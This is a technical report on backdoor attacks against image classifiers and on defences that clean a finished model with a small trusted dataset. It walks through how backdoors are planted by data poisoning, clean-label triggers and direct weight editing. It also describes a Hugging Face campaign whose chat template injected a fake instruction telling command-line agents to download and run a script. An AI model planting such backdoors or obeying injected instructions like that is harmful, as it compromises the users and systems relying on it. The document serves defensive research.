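# Removing backdoors from a finished classifier with clean data

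## Backdoored classifiers and what their users can do

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit" for road signs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which use layers of simple units to turn pixels into a score for every class. The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs through a large collection of labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels.

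A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it produce an attacker's chosen output whenever the input has a certain pattern or change, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its user expects. Cleaning, also called purification, mitigation or removal, means changing the finished model so that the backdoor stops working while normal accuracy is kept.

The usual example is a sticker on a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector on photographs of U.S. road signs in three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They added copies of the stop sign images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and labelled them "speed limit". The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model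 trained without the altered images. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A routine test would not have caught the backdoor, because a buyer checks a model on held-out images, and none of those contains the square. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs did fall, from 88.3% to 82.9%. But to notice the drop, a buyer would need an otherwise identical model without the backdoor for comparison, and a buyer who had one would not need the suspect model.

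### How a backdoor gets in

Poisoning the training data requires the least access. The attacker slips altered examples into the training set, and an honest trainer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the classifier. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the other training data, such as one insider on a data-collection team. In their face-recognition tests, about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 gave the attacker a success rate above 90%.

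A dishonest trainer has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues considered a user who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside company and gets back finished weights. The company can poison the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or write some of the weights by hand. The user can only check accuracy on a private test set. Tampering with the training code has much the same effect, but *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, counts it as a separate route.

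An attacker can also add a backdoor without any training, by editing a finished model's weights directly, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They first silenced neurons one at a time and measured accuracy on about a hundred sample images to find neurons the network could do without. Among these, they picked the ones whose activity differed most between clean and triggered images. They enlarged the weights feeding these neurons until their activity on the two kinds of image hardly overlapped, then connected them to the score of the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on every model they edited, reduced accuracy by about three points, and needed no access to the original training data.

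How the attacker inserted the backdoor matters for cleaning because it determines how much control they had over where the backdoor sits in the weights. An attacker who only poisons data has to accept whatever the training run produces, while one who trains the model or edits its weights can arrange the backdoor to resist a defence they know about. The user of a finished model cannot tell which of these happened. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark of cleaning methods, therefore covers only methods that assume an attacker with full control of training.

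### Kinds of trigger

Write x for a clean image, p for the attacker's pattern, and m for a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere. A patch trigger replaces the pixels under the mask:

x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The yellow square is a patch, and "BadNets" has become the name of the standard patch attack as well as of the paper. A blended trigger mixes the pattern in at a strength α between 0 and 1:

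x̂ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ p

Setting α = 1 gives the patch again. Setting α near 0, with a mask over the whole image, gives a faint overlay. Chen and colleagues introduced the attack that benchmarks call Blended, which lays a barely visible picture, often a Hello Kitty cartoon, over the entire image.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) triggers the backdoor by slightly warping the whole image, without adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran draw one set of random displacements on a coarse 4-by-4 grid, smooth it out to full resolution, and use it to shift the pixels of every image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack worked 99.55% of the time, and the backdoored classifier was 94.15% accurate on clean images. In a test with human inspectors, 38.6% of the warped images passed as genuine, compared with 8.7% of patched and 1.4% of blended ones. With a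 plain version of the training, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy for existing detectors to find. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by also training on images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the attacker's warp sets off the backdoor.

With an input-specific trigger, every image gets its own pattern. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran trained a second network to generate a trigger for each image. They also trained the classifier to give the correct label when an image carried another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger worked 99.32% of the time, and images with another image's trigger still got their true label 88.16% of the time. So for the most part, there is no single pattern that works on every image for a defender to find.

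Most attacks in the literature make the classifier assign triggered images from all classes to a single target class. This is a convention, and other mappings are possible. The stop-sign attack has one source class, and Gu and colleagues also trained a digit recogniser that classifies each triggered digit as the next one up.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

The BadNets training set labeled stickered stop signs as "speed limit", a mismatch that anyone who looked through the data would have seen. This is called dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds a signal only to images that already belong to the target class, such as real speed-limit signs, and leaves their labels correct. At test time, the attacker adds the same signal to a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "speed limit".

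The attack is difficult because the network can learn to recognise a speed-limit sign from the sign itself, without learning the trigger. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that stamping an arbitrary trigger on target-class images failed on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker altered a very large share of the class, such as 70%.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any labels, using a faint ramp of brightness on handwritten digits and a faint sine wave on traffic signs. Benchmarks list the attack as SIG. Success on the digits dropped quickly when less than 20% of the target class was altered, whereas earlier dirty-label attacks, which also changed the labels, had worked with 1 to 4% of samples corrupted. The attacker can partly compensate by using a stronger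 signal at test time, when nobody is inspecting a training set. With 30% of the images of the digit 4 altered, the success rate rose from 67% at the training strength to 90% at slightly under three times that strength. The traffic-sign results look weaker than their headline rates, which average only the seven classes the attack fooled most often.

Zeng and colleagues made clean-label attacks much more effective by choosing the trigger instead of accepting an arbitrary one. Their Narcissus attack uses a substitute model to compute a small perturbation that makes that model classify images more strongly as the target class. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some loosely related public images, but no examples of the other classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, poisoning 0.05% of the training set gave 85.81% success, while earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.72%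 at the same poisoning rate. Such a trigger resembles real features of the class, which makes the backdoor harder to distinguish from what the model is supposed to learn. Abad and colleagues found that researchers test the great majority of defences only on dirty-label attacks.

### Measuring the backdoor and its removal

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. On a test set of 10,000 images in ten equal classes, one of which is the target, it might be 94% before cleaning and 93% after.

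To measure the backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class, and recovery accuracy is the share it assigns to their true classes. Before cleaning, the model assigns 8,910 images to the target class, an ASR of 99%. After cleaning, it assigns 180 to the target class, an ASR of 2%, and 8,100 to their true classes, a recovery accuracy of 90%. It assigns the remaining 720 images, 8%, to other wrong classes.

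Two papers can report quite different ASRs for the same model if only one of them leaves out the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define ASR over the whole test set. If the cleaned model classifies all 1,000 target-class images correctly, they count as successful attacks under that definition, and the ASR in this example is 11.8% instead of 2%.

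A low ASR alone can be misleading because it measures only how often triggered images are assigned to the attacker's target class. Suppose that, after cleaning, a sign classifier labels every stickered stop sign "warning". Its ASR would be zero, but a car relying on it still would not stop. A classifier so damaged that it guesses at random among ten classes would have an ASR of about 10%, which looks like a large improvement on 99%. Clean accuracy would reveal the second failure, but only recovery accuracy would reveal the first.

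Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call recovery accuracy "robust accuracy" in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences. They point out that ASR and recovery accuracy add up to at most 1. The shortfall from 1 is the share of triggered images classified as neither the target class nor their true class, 8% in the worked example, and they read a smaller shortfall as a better ability to recover the true label. In their tests the shortfall grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to a German traffic-sign dataset (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They take this to mean that recovery is harder when there are more wrong answers available. That is probably right, but low clean accuracy is also part of the explanation. Their unattacked model had a clean accuracy of only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, and no cleaning method should be expected to classify triggered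 images much better than an unattacked model classifies plain ones. The traffic signs are better evidence for the effect of class count, because the shortfall there was larger than on CIFAR-10 even though clean accuracy was higher (98.11% against 93.65%). Because clean accuracy limits recovery, a recovery figure means little without the clean accuracy on the same data.

Benchmarks often boil these numbers down to a single score. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

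DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative fall counts as zero. The worked example scores (0.97 − 0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.98. Doing nothing at all scores 0.5, so the useful part of the scale is its upper half. DER takes no account of recovery, and the classifier that labels stickered stop signs "warning" would do very well on it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a companion score, the robust improvement rate, which puts the gain in recovery accuracy in place of the fall in ASR. On that score the example gets about 0.94.

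### Where a defence can act

Before training, a defender with access to the dataset can search for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, a defender who controls the process can design it to keep the model from learning the backdoor. After training, a defender has only the model to work on. Once the model is in use, a defender can screen each query, for example by overlaying other pictures on the input and flagging it if the model keeps giving the same answer. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training and 33% during it. They think the emphasis on defences after training is misplaced, because the attack has already succeeded by then and the earlier stages offer better chances of stopping it. But someone who downloads a model from a public hub or inherits a legacy system can't intervene at those earlier stages.

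A defence applied to a finished model is called a post-training defence or, in some papers, a deployment-phase defence. But Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reserve "deployment stage" for protecting a compressed model on a device from attackers who tamper with its weights there.

Post-training work divides further into detecting whether a model has a backdoor, identifying the target class, and cleaning the model. One computation can serve more than one of these tasks. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) take every ordered pair of classes and look for the smallest single change that makes the model classify most images of the first class as the second. In a model without a backdoor, this change has to be fairly large. If one pair needs a far smaller change than the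 rest, that suggests a backdoor with that pair as its source and target classes, and the change is a rough copy of the trigger.

When a backdoor is detected, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, advise replacing the model if a replacement exists and cleaning it otherwise. They say the cleaned model should assign triggered images to their original class, without a significant drop in clean accuracy. Many cleaning methods skip detection and treat any model, including models that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues complain that papers seldom report how a defence affects such models.

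### What the defender has and lacks

The defender in this setting can read, change or delete any of the model's weights. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of trusted, trigger-free examples with correct labels, covering every class, but has no triggered examples and no training data. Wang and colleagues also specify that the defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor, knows nothing about the trigger, and has no backdoor-free classifier for the same task to compare against.

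The clean set is the assumption most open to question. It has to come from outside the training set. Xiang and colleagues give the example of two separate databases of dog breeds, one used to train the classifier and the other available to the defender. For road signs, a user could photograph some. The set must also be trusted, and a defender who collects pictures from the internet cannot vouch for them just by looking, because a clean-label poisoned image looks right and has the right label.

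Even a trustworthy clean set contains no direct information about the backdoor, because the model classifies ordinary images correctly, as the attacker intended. A backdoored model and one without a backdoor can have the same error on the clean set, so a method that only tries to reduce that error gets almost no signal for removing the backdoor. Cleaning therefore needs a further assumption about what a backdoor looks like inside a network.

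### Three families of cleaning methods

Some methods assume that the backdoor depends on a limited number of units that the classifier does not need for ordinary images. Gu and colleagues had seen signs of this in their road-sign model, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The remedy is pruning, which sets the suspect weights or channels to zero. A channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional layer. Fine-Pruning, from 2018, was the first of these methods. Later ones rank channels by other measures, learn a mask over them, or limit how active each can become.

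Other methods start from the input. If a trigger can make the classifier assign images of any class to the target class, the defender may be able to compute a stand-in trigger, an input change with the same effect, using only the model and the clean set. The defender adds the stand-in to clean images, keeps their true labels, and trains the model until the stand-in no longer changes its predictions. The stand-in can look different from the real trigger, but it has to exploit the same weakness, which is harder to count on when the real trigger varies from input to input.

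The remaining methods continue training the whole model on the clean set, which is called fine-tuning, without trying to find the units or the trigger. The backdoor should fade as the weights change. But because the model already does well on clean images, ordinary fine-tuning may hardly change the weights, so much of the research on these methods is about forcing a larger change without ruining accuracy.

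Surveys group these methods differently. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues divide them into methods that modify the network's structure and methods that tune its weights, and they put Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that computes a stand-in trigger, under tuning. Dunnett and colleagues list it with methods that synthesise a trigger and then unlearn it, but note that it is really a pruning method. Some methods do fit more than one family. AWM, which Dunnett and colleagues also describe, searches for a harmful input change and then uses it to learn which filters to suppress. Any claim that "pruning" beats "fine-tuning", or the reverse, therefore depends on how the survey making it groups the methods.

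## Why clean a model instead of discarding it

Someone who suspects that a classifier has a backdoor can stop using it. Xiang and colleagues recommend this once their method has detected an attack, and mention fine-tuning the backdoor away only as a further option. Cleaning is for people who can't replace the model, or who can't tell whether they need to.

### Who is stuck with a suspect model

Xiang and colleagues give three reasons to study finished models. A phone app can put one classifier in the hands of millions of users who never see its training set, a legacy system can outlast its training data, and some organisations pay an outside company to train their models because training takes so much computation. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) add that critical infrastructure often runs on legacy classifiers. They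 assume that the user has enough clean data to test a model but too little to train a substitute.

Cleaning suits app users much less than it suits an operator who has the weight file but no training data and no budget for a new model. Someone with the app on a phone can try it on their own pictures but usually can't change the weights inside it, so their situation is a better argument for detection.

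Discarding a model also wastes the money already spent on it. IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI research programme in 2020 solely to detect backdoors, and extended it in 2022 to cover removal as well. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that discarding a valuable model after detecting a backdoor was "often impractical and undesirable".

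Other people's weights are easy to obtain. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. That count includes language models and many other kinds of models besides image classifiers, and it doesn't show how many deployed classifiers use third-party weights.

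An attacker can get into this supply in several ways. Reese and colleagues describe PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers used a misspelt name to lure users into downloading a tampered model. They also describe how researchers at the security company Wiz exploited misconfigured systems at SAP and Hugging Face to reach customers' private models. An attacker with the same access could have altered the models. Attackers can also tamper with the training data. Some large image collections are spread over many web domains, and when one of these domains expires, anyone can buy it and serve altered pictures to the next person who downloads the collection.

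### What has turned up so far

Düzgün's scan of the 3.27 million repositories found five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads in total. All five were language models, and two attackers were responsible.

The attacker behind the larger campaign, Mir2k, appended a Windows remote-control program to the end of each model file, past the point where loading software stops reading. Mir2k later rewrote the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before it reaches the model. The new template made the model start its replies with a command that would unpack and start the malware. In the other campaign, when the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

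The second campaign had a trigger and a hidden behaviour, so it was a backdoor of a kind, but its rule was ordinary program code in the template. Cleaning would have changed the weights and left the template and the appended program untouched. Düzgün offers a tool that rebuilds the file without the malicious parts and keeps every weight unchanged. Because the tool never runs the model, it can't find a trigger learned in the weights.

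TrojAI researchers looked for learned triggers by running their detectors on models from public repositories, and found no coordinated attack on any widely deployed system. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists three real poisoning incidents, involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new inputs after release, and the attackers fed them bad ones. NIST does not describe a hidden trigger in any of the three incidents.

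Neither the TrojAI report nor the NIST taxonomy contains a documented case of a backdoor in the weights of a deployed classifier. This is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests, an attacker has good reason to use the trigger sparingly, and the detectors used in the search make mistakes. Reese and colleagues warn against treating the lack of documented cases as a guarantee of safety. Still, it suggests that most of the models people might clean today never had a backdoor.

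### Rejecting every suspect model

The argument for discarding a backdoored model is that no one can promise much about a cleaned one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem and say that a defender can't be certain that nothing is left. Replacing the model removes that doubt, but the defender then has to trust the new supplier. If a good replacement exists and a mistake could kill someone, there seems to be little reason to clean the model instead.

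But a buyer has to judge whether a model is backdoored before rejecting it, and that judgment is often wrong. In each TrojAI round, competing teams submitted detectors to sort backdoored models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues later counted how many of the teams' best detectors misjudged each clean model. In nine of the first twelve rounds, which covered text as well as images, at least half of the detectors wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. The final image-classification round went much better, with only one such model out of 108. In some rounds, the false alarms fell more often on models with stronger adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed inputs to make a model more robust). A buyer who rejects every flagged model might therefore turn away some of the more carefully built ones.

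The teams that built these detectors also had help that an ordinary buyer lacks, because IARPA gave them example models labelled as clean or backdoored. Xiang and colleagues consider access to such examples unrealistic in practice.

False alarms matter more because real backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag nine backdoored ones and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. Someone choosing between a dozen similar downloads can easily replace a wrongly flagged model, but the operator of a legacy system can't.

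Such an operator could keep part of the model in service. Xiang and colleagues suggest that if a detector also identifies the classes involved, decisions for the other classes might still be trustworthy. In the road-sign example, the operator would still trust "warning" but doubt every "speed limit", whatever the picture shows. Doubting the target class for all images helps because a backdoor trained on one source class can also affect others. An attacker who poisons only stop signs may create a trigger that also makes the model classify warning signs as speed limits.

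### Rebuilding from trusted parts

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prefer to build a new classifier from whatever they can show to be sound. They consider a user who downloads an encoder, a large network that turns images into general-purpose features, and trains a small classifier on top of it using data the user has collected. The encoder, the data or both may be poisoned. The user has no separate clean set and too little memory to retrain the whole network.

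Their argument is that a defender who hunts for poison has to find all of it, and has to guess what it looks like. Finding a few clean examples is easier and needs fewer guesses about the attack. Their method, Trusted Core or T-Core, works outwards from those examples:

1. It trains a model on all the data and picks a few images per class whose relations to other images stay stable from layer to layer. These are the seeds.
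2. It makes the model unlearn the seeds while it goes on learning the remaining data. The images that the model now predicts worst are taken to be clean like the seeds, and join them.
3. It uses this trusted subset to decide which of the encoder's channels to keep, by making the network unlearn and then recover.
4. It trains the new classifier from the trusted images and channels, and keeps adding images as they prove credible.

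Zhang and colleagues also show that methods for finding poisoned images can work badly in this setting. They poisoned 20% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and tried six methods of finding the altered images. With no defence, a patch attack worked 92% of the time. The best of the six methods reduced this to 59% by throwing out half of the poisoned images, along with 37% of the clean ones. Several of these methods rely on poisoned images being separate from clean ones in the network's features, and this separation disappears when only the small classifier on top is trained.

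Zhang and colleagues report that none of 14 existing defences matched T-Core across five image datasets and twelve attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older defences, because most of them assume the defender can train the whole network.

T-Core assumes that its user has the training data but no clean set. The holder of a finished classifier has a clean set but no training data, so T-Core is of little use to them. They could use its third step, which seems to need only the encoder and some trusted images, but that would amount to pruning. Zhang and colleagues do without a clean set because they doubt that users can always get one, and that doubt applies equally to cleaning.

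### Checking where the model came from

Provenance checks establish who published a model and whether anyone has changed the file since. They would defeat the misspelt-name trick and expose tampering on a hosting service. Unlike a detector, they don't depend on what the trigger looks like.

Provenance checks fail when the publisher is honest but the training data was bad. A laboratory that trained on pictures from a hijacked domain would release a backdoored model with flawless provenance records. A malicious employee could do the same, and Reese and colleagues point out that insiders start with legitimate access to the data and the weights. Provenance also has to be recorded when the model is made. An operator who has lost the training data for an old classifier has probably lost those records too.

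### Filtering inputs at run time

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged and is meant to stop the trigger from reaching the model or taking effect. In TrojAI's 2024 image-classification round, filtering worked better than weight pruning, a simple form of cleaning. A team from the research institute SRI trained a second network to compare the classifier's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean reference images, and to reject images that looked triggered. This filter cut attack success to 20% and kept accuracy at 84% on backdoored models and 91% on models without backdoors. A version that corrected the internal activity instead of rejecting the image cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% and 98%, respectively. Pruning cut attack success to 24% but left accuracy at 71% on backdoored models and 51% on models without backdoors.

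SRI's result depended on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, which taught the second network what a triggered image does. Someone with a single suspect model has no such collection, but simpler filters need less. A Boston University team blurred each image before classifying it, reasoning that triggers consist of fine detail. Attackers have since built triggers out of broad, gradual changes across the whole image, and blurring should have little effect on those.

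Zhang and colleagues exclude run-time defences from their analysis on the grounds that they can require up to a hundred times as much processing and often give up too much accuracy for the security gained. The filter also has to run for as long as the model does, because the backdoor remains. Rejecting an image also leaves it unclassified. A photo-tagging service can skip a picture, but a car approaching a stop sign needs some other way to identify it.

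### Cleaning without a verdict

A defender who cleans every model doesn't have to decide which ones are backdoored or set a detection threshold. A backdoor that every detector would miss gets the same treatment as an obvious one.

Theory gives some support to cleaning a model without first detecting a backdoor. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no feasible computation distinguishes the model from an honestly trained one. A defender facing such a backdoor can't wait for detection before acting. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) then proved that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove even these backdoors without detecting them. The idea comes from random self-reducibility, a property of certain problems that lets one answer a particular question by asking random ones and combining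 the answers. Roughly, the defender avoids giving the model the attacker's chosen input directly. The method works without access to the weights, so it is closer to a wrapper around the model than to cleaning in this report's sense. It also relies on mathematical structure in the correct answers, and the correct labels for photographs of road signs have no obvious structure of that kind.

Cleaning models without first deciding whether each has a backdoor can reduce the accuracy of those that don't. In the example above, a defender who cleaned all 10,000 models would alter 9,990 that had no backdoor, and any accuracy those models lost would bring no added protection. In an especially bad case, pruning left SRI's backdoor-free classifiers with 51% accuracy.

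A model without a planted backdoor can still have weaknesses that resemble one. TrojAI evaluators computed small patches for traffic-sign classifiers and found some that fairly often fooled models with no backdoor. Patches unrelated to a planted trigger never worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers nearly always worked. A cleaning method that made a model less sensitive to such patches would therefore do some good even if the model had no backdoor.

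Cleaning a model without first checking it for a backdoor has another drawback, which accuracy figures don't measure. Xiang and colleagues note that detecting a backdoor in one copy of a phone app's classifier may expose an attack on everyone who uses the app. A defender who simply cleans their own copy never learns that there was an attack to report, so the other users still have the backdoor and the supplier's reputation is unaffected.

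### What official bodies advise

NIST's taxonomy describes pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as steps to take once a backdoor has been found. It cautions that most defences were designed for convolutional image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and that newer kinds of trigger would challenge methods that reconstruct the trigger or inspect the model. NIST offers no remedy against attackers who control the training code or settings, and it calls designing models that withstand poisoning in the supply chain a "critical open problem".

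Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, run-time filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring of the model's behaviour. They do not list cleaning, although TrojAI spent part of its final year on it.

One proposal is to combine cleaning with a lightweight filter that sets aside suspicious inputs while the model is running. The defender would later use these inputs to correct the model offline. This would help the defender considerably, because even a few genuine triggered images would directly reveal what the backdoor responds to.

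## Cutting out the units that carry the backdoor

Pruning can remove a backdoor cleanly only if the backdoor and the normal task use separate parts of the network. Dunnett and colleagues trace this separability hypothesis to Gu and colleagues' original attack paper. Even if the hypothesis is right, a defender without triggered images has to infer which parts respond to the trigger.

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, turned the idea into a definition. They say a network has a backdoor exactly when it contains a small set of neurons that some inconspicuous trigger can activate, and the network predicts the target class whenever those neurons are active. They don't say how small the set has to be, and they accept that some weights may serve both the backdoor and normal classification. The definition also gives no way to find the neurons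 from clean images, and most pruning research since 2018 has focused on this problem.

### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor on top of its normal task only if it has capacity to spare. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face recogniser, they found channels that stayed almost silent on clean images and became active on triggered ones. A defender without the trigger can observe only the silence, so the method uses that as its warning sign:

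1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activity of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Set the quietest channel to zero and measure accuracy on clean images.
3. Repeat with the next quietest channel until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what remains of the network on the clean set.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a channel there changes the network's behaviour more.

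Pruning passed through roughly three phases in the three networks tested. The first channels removed were inactive on all images, so removing them changed nothing. The next channels responded to the trigger but not to clean images, and removing them made attack success collapse while accuracy held. After that, the defender began removing channels that the normal task needs, and stopped when accuracy dropped. Attack success collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's channels were gone. The defender can't see this collapse, because measuring attack success requires the trigger, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy drops and hope that they have passed the second phase by then.

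Liu and colleagues rebuilt three earlier attacks and stopped pruning once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the target person, and pruning alone cut the attack's success from 99% to 0%. Success fell from 77% to 13% on a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% on road signs with a Post-it. The road-sign figures measure the share of the network's accuracy that was lost rather than ordinary ASR, because this version of the attack had no target class and the Post-it made the network choose either of the two wrong answers.

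The first method in this family adds fine-tuning to pruning because an attacker can defeat pruning alone. The paper demonstrates this with an attack that forces normal and backdoor behaviour into the same channels, so that a defender can't remove one without the other. Fine-tuning can still adjust the weights of a shared channel, so the method doesn't rely solely on the two behaviours being separable. With both steps, the success rate of the original road-sign attack fell from 99% to 29%. In the best cases, the full method reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

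It is unclear how well Fine-Pruning works against newer attacks. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Blended attack had a success rate of 10% after Fine-Pruning, while *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 99%. Both tests used the same network design, CIFAR-10, and a clean set amounting to 5% of the training data. Each paper proposes a rival method, so its figures for older methods deserve some caution.

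### Scoring channels without the trigger

BNP, a 2022 method, uses the spread of a channel's values as well as their average. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using a mean and standard deviation stored during training. If the training set was poisoned, these stored figures reflect both clean and triggered images. A channel that responds to the trigger has two separate clusters of values, one from clean images and one from triggered images, but the defender's clean data produces only the first. The channel's stored mean and standard deviation (μₛ and σₛ) should therefore differ from those the defender measures (μ꜀ and σ꜀).

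As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, BNP treats both sets of values as bell curves and scores the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

score = ln(σ꜀ / σₛ) + (σₛ² + (μₛ − μ꜀)²) / (2σ꜀²) − 1/2

Suppose that a channel averages 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. If 10% of the training images had the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5, the stored standard deviation is 1.80, and the channel's score is 0.66. If only 1% had it, the score is 0.014, barely above the 0 of a channel that doesn't respond to the trigger. BNP should therefore have more trouble when attackers poison few images. Dunnett and colleagues object that the evidence for the two clumps comes from a single filter, and that nobody has shown how the scores are distributed across all the layers.

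*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced CLP, a method that needs no images. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A trigger is often a small change to an image with a large effect on the classifier's output, so the channels that carry the backdoor should be unusually sensitive. CLP estimates an upper limit on each channel's sensitivity from the weights alone. It arranges a filter's weights as a matrix and takes the largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input.

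To check the idea, the CLP researchers compared this score with the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference between a channel's output on an image and its output on the same image with the trigger added. The two were strongly correlated. Researchers can use TAC to test a method, but defenders can't use it to clean a model because they don't have the trigger.

BNP and CLP use the same pruning rule. Within each layer, they remove any channel whose score is more than λ standard deviations above the layer's mean, where the defender chooses λ. For example, if 63 channels in a 64-channel layer score 1.0 and one scores 4.0, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.37. With λ = 3, the threshold is 2.16, so the rule prunes only the channel that scores 4.0.

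The rule can fail when several channels have high scores. If seven of the 64 channels score 4.0, the mean rises to 1.33 and the standard deviation to 0.94. This raises the threshold to 4.14, so the rule removes none of the seven. Higher scores wouldn't change this, because the threshold would rise with them. With λ = 3, the rule can remove a group of equally high-scoring channels only if they make up less than a tenth of the layer.

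The CLP researchers report that their method matched or beat the best existing defences without needing the clean data those defences used. But when Lin and colleagues tested eight existing defences against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP left an average ASR of 78%, the highest of the eight. They suspect this is because CLP computes its score only where batch normalisation follows a convolution. Unlike the other defences, CLP can't be misled by a contaminated clean set.

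### Disturbing the network to find its weak points

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that easily cause errors when slightly altered. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang changed the weights of a network's neurons and their biases (the constants they add to their weighted inputs) by small proportions, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks lost their accuracy much more easily than ordinary ones, and their errors tended towards the target class. A likely explanation is that a neuron trained to respond strongly to the trigger needs only a small change to respond without it.

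ANP turns this weakness into a min-max problem, in which an inner step finds the worst disturbance and an outer step adjusts the model to withstand it:

min over m of { λ·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − λ) · max over ξ, ζ of L((m + ξ) ⊙ w, (1 + ζ) ⊙ b) }

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is its error on the clean set. The mask m holds one value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The disturbances ξ and ζ can take any value between −ε and ε. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the undisturbed network counts.

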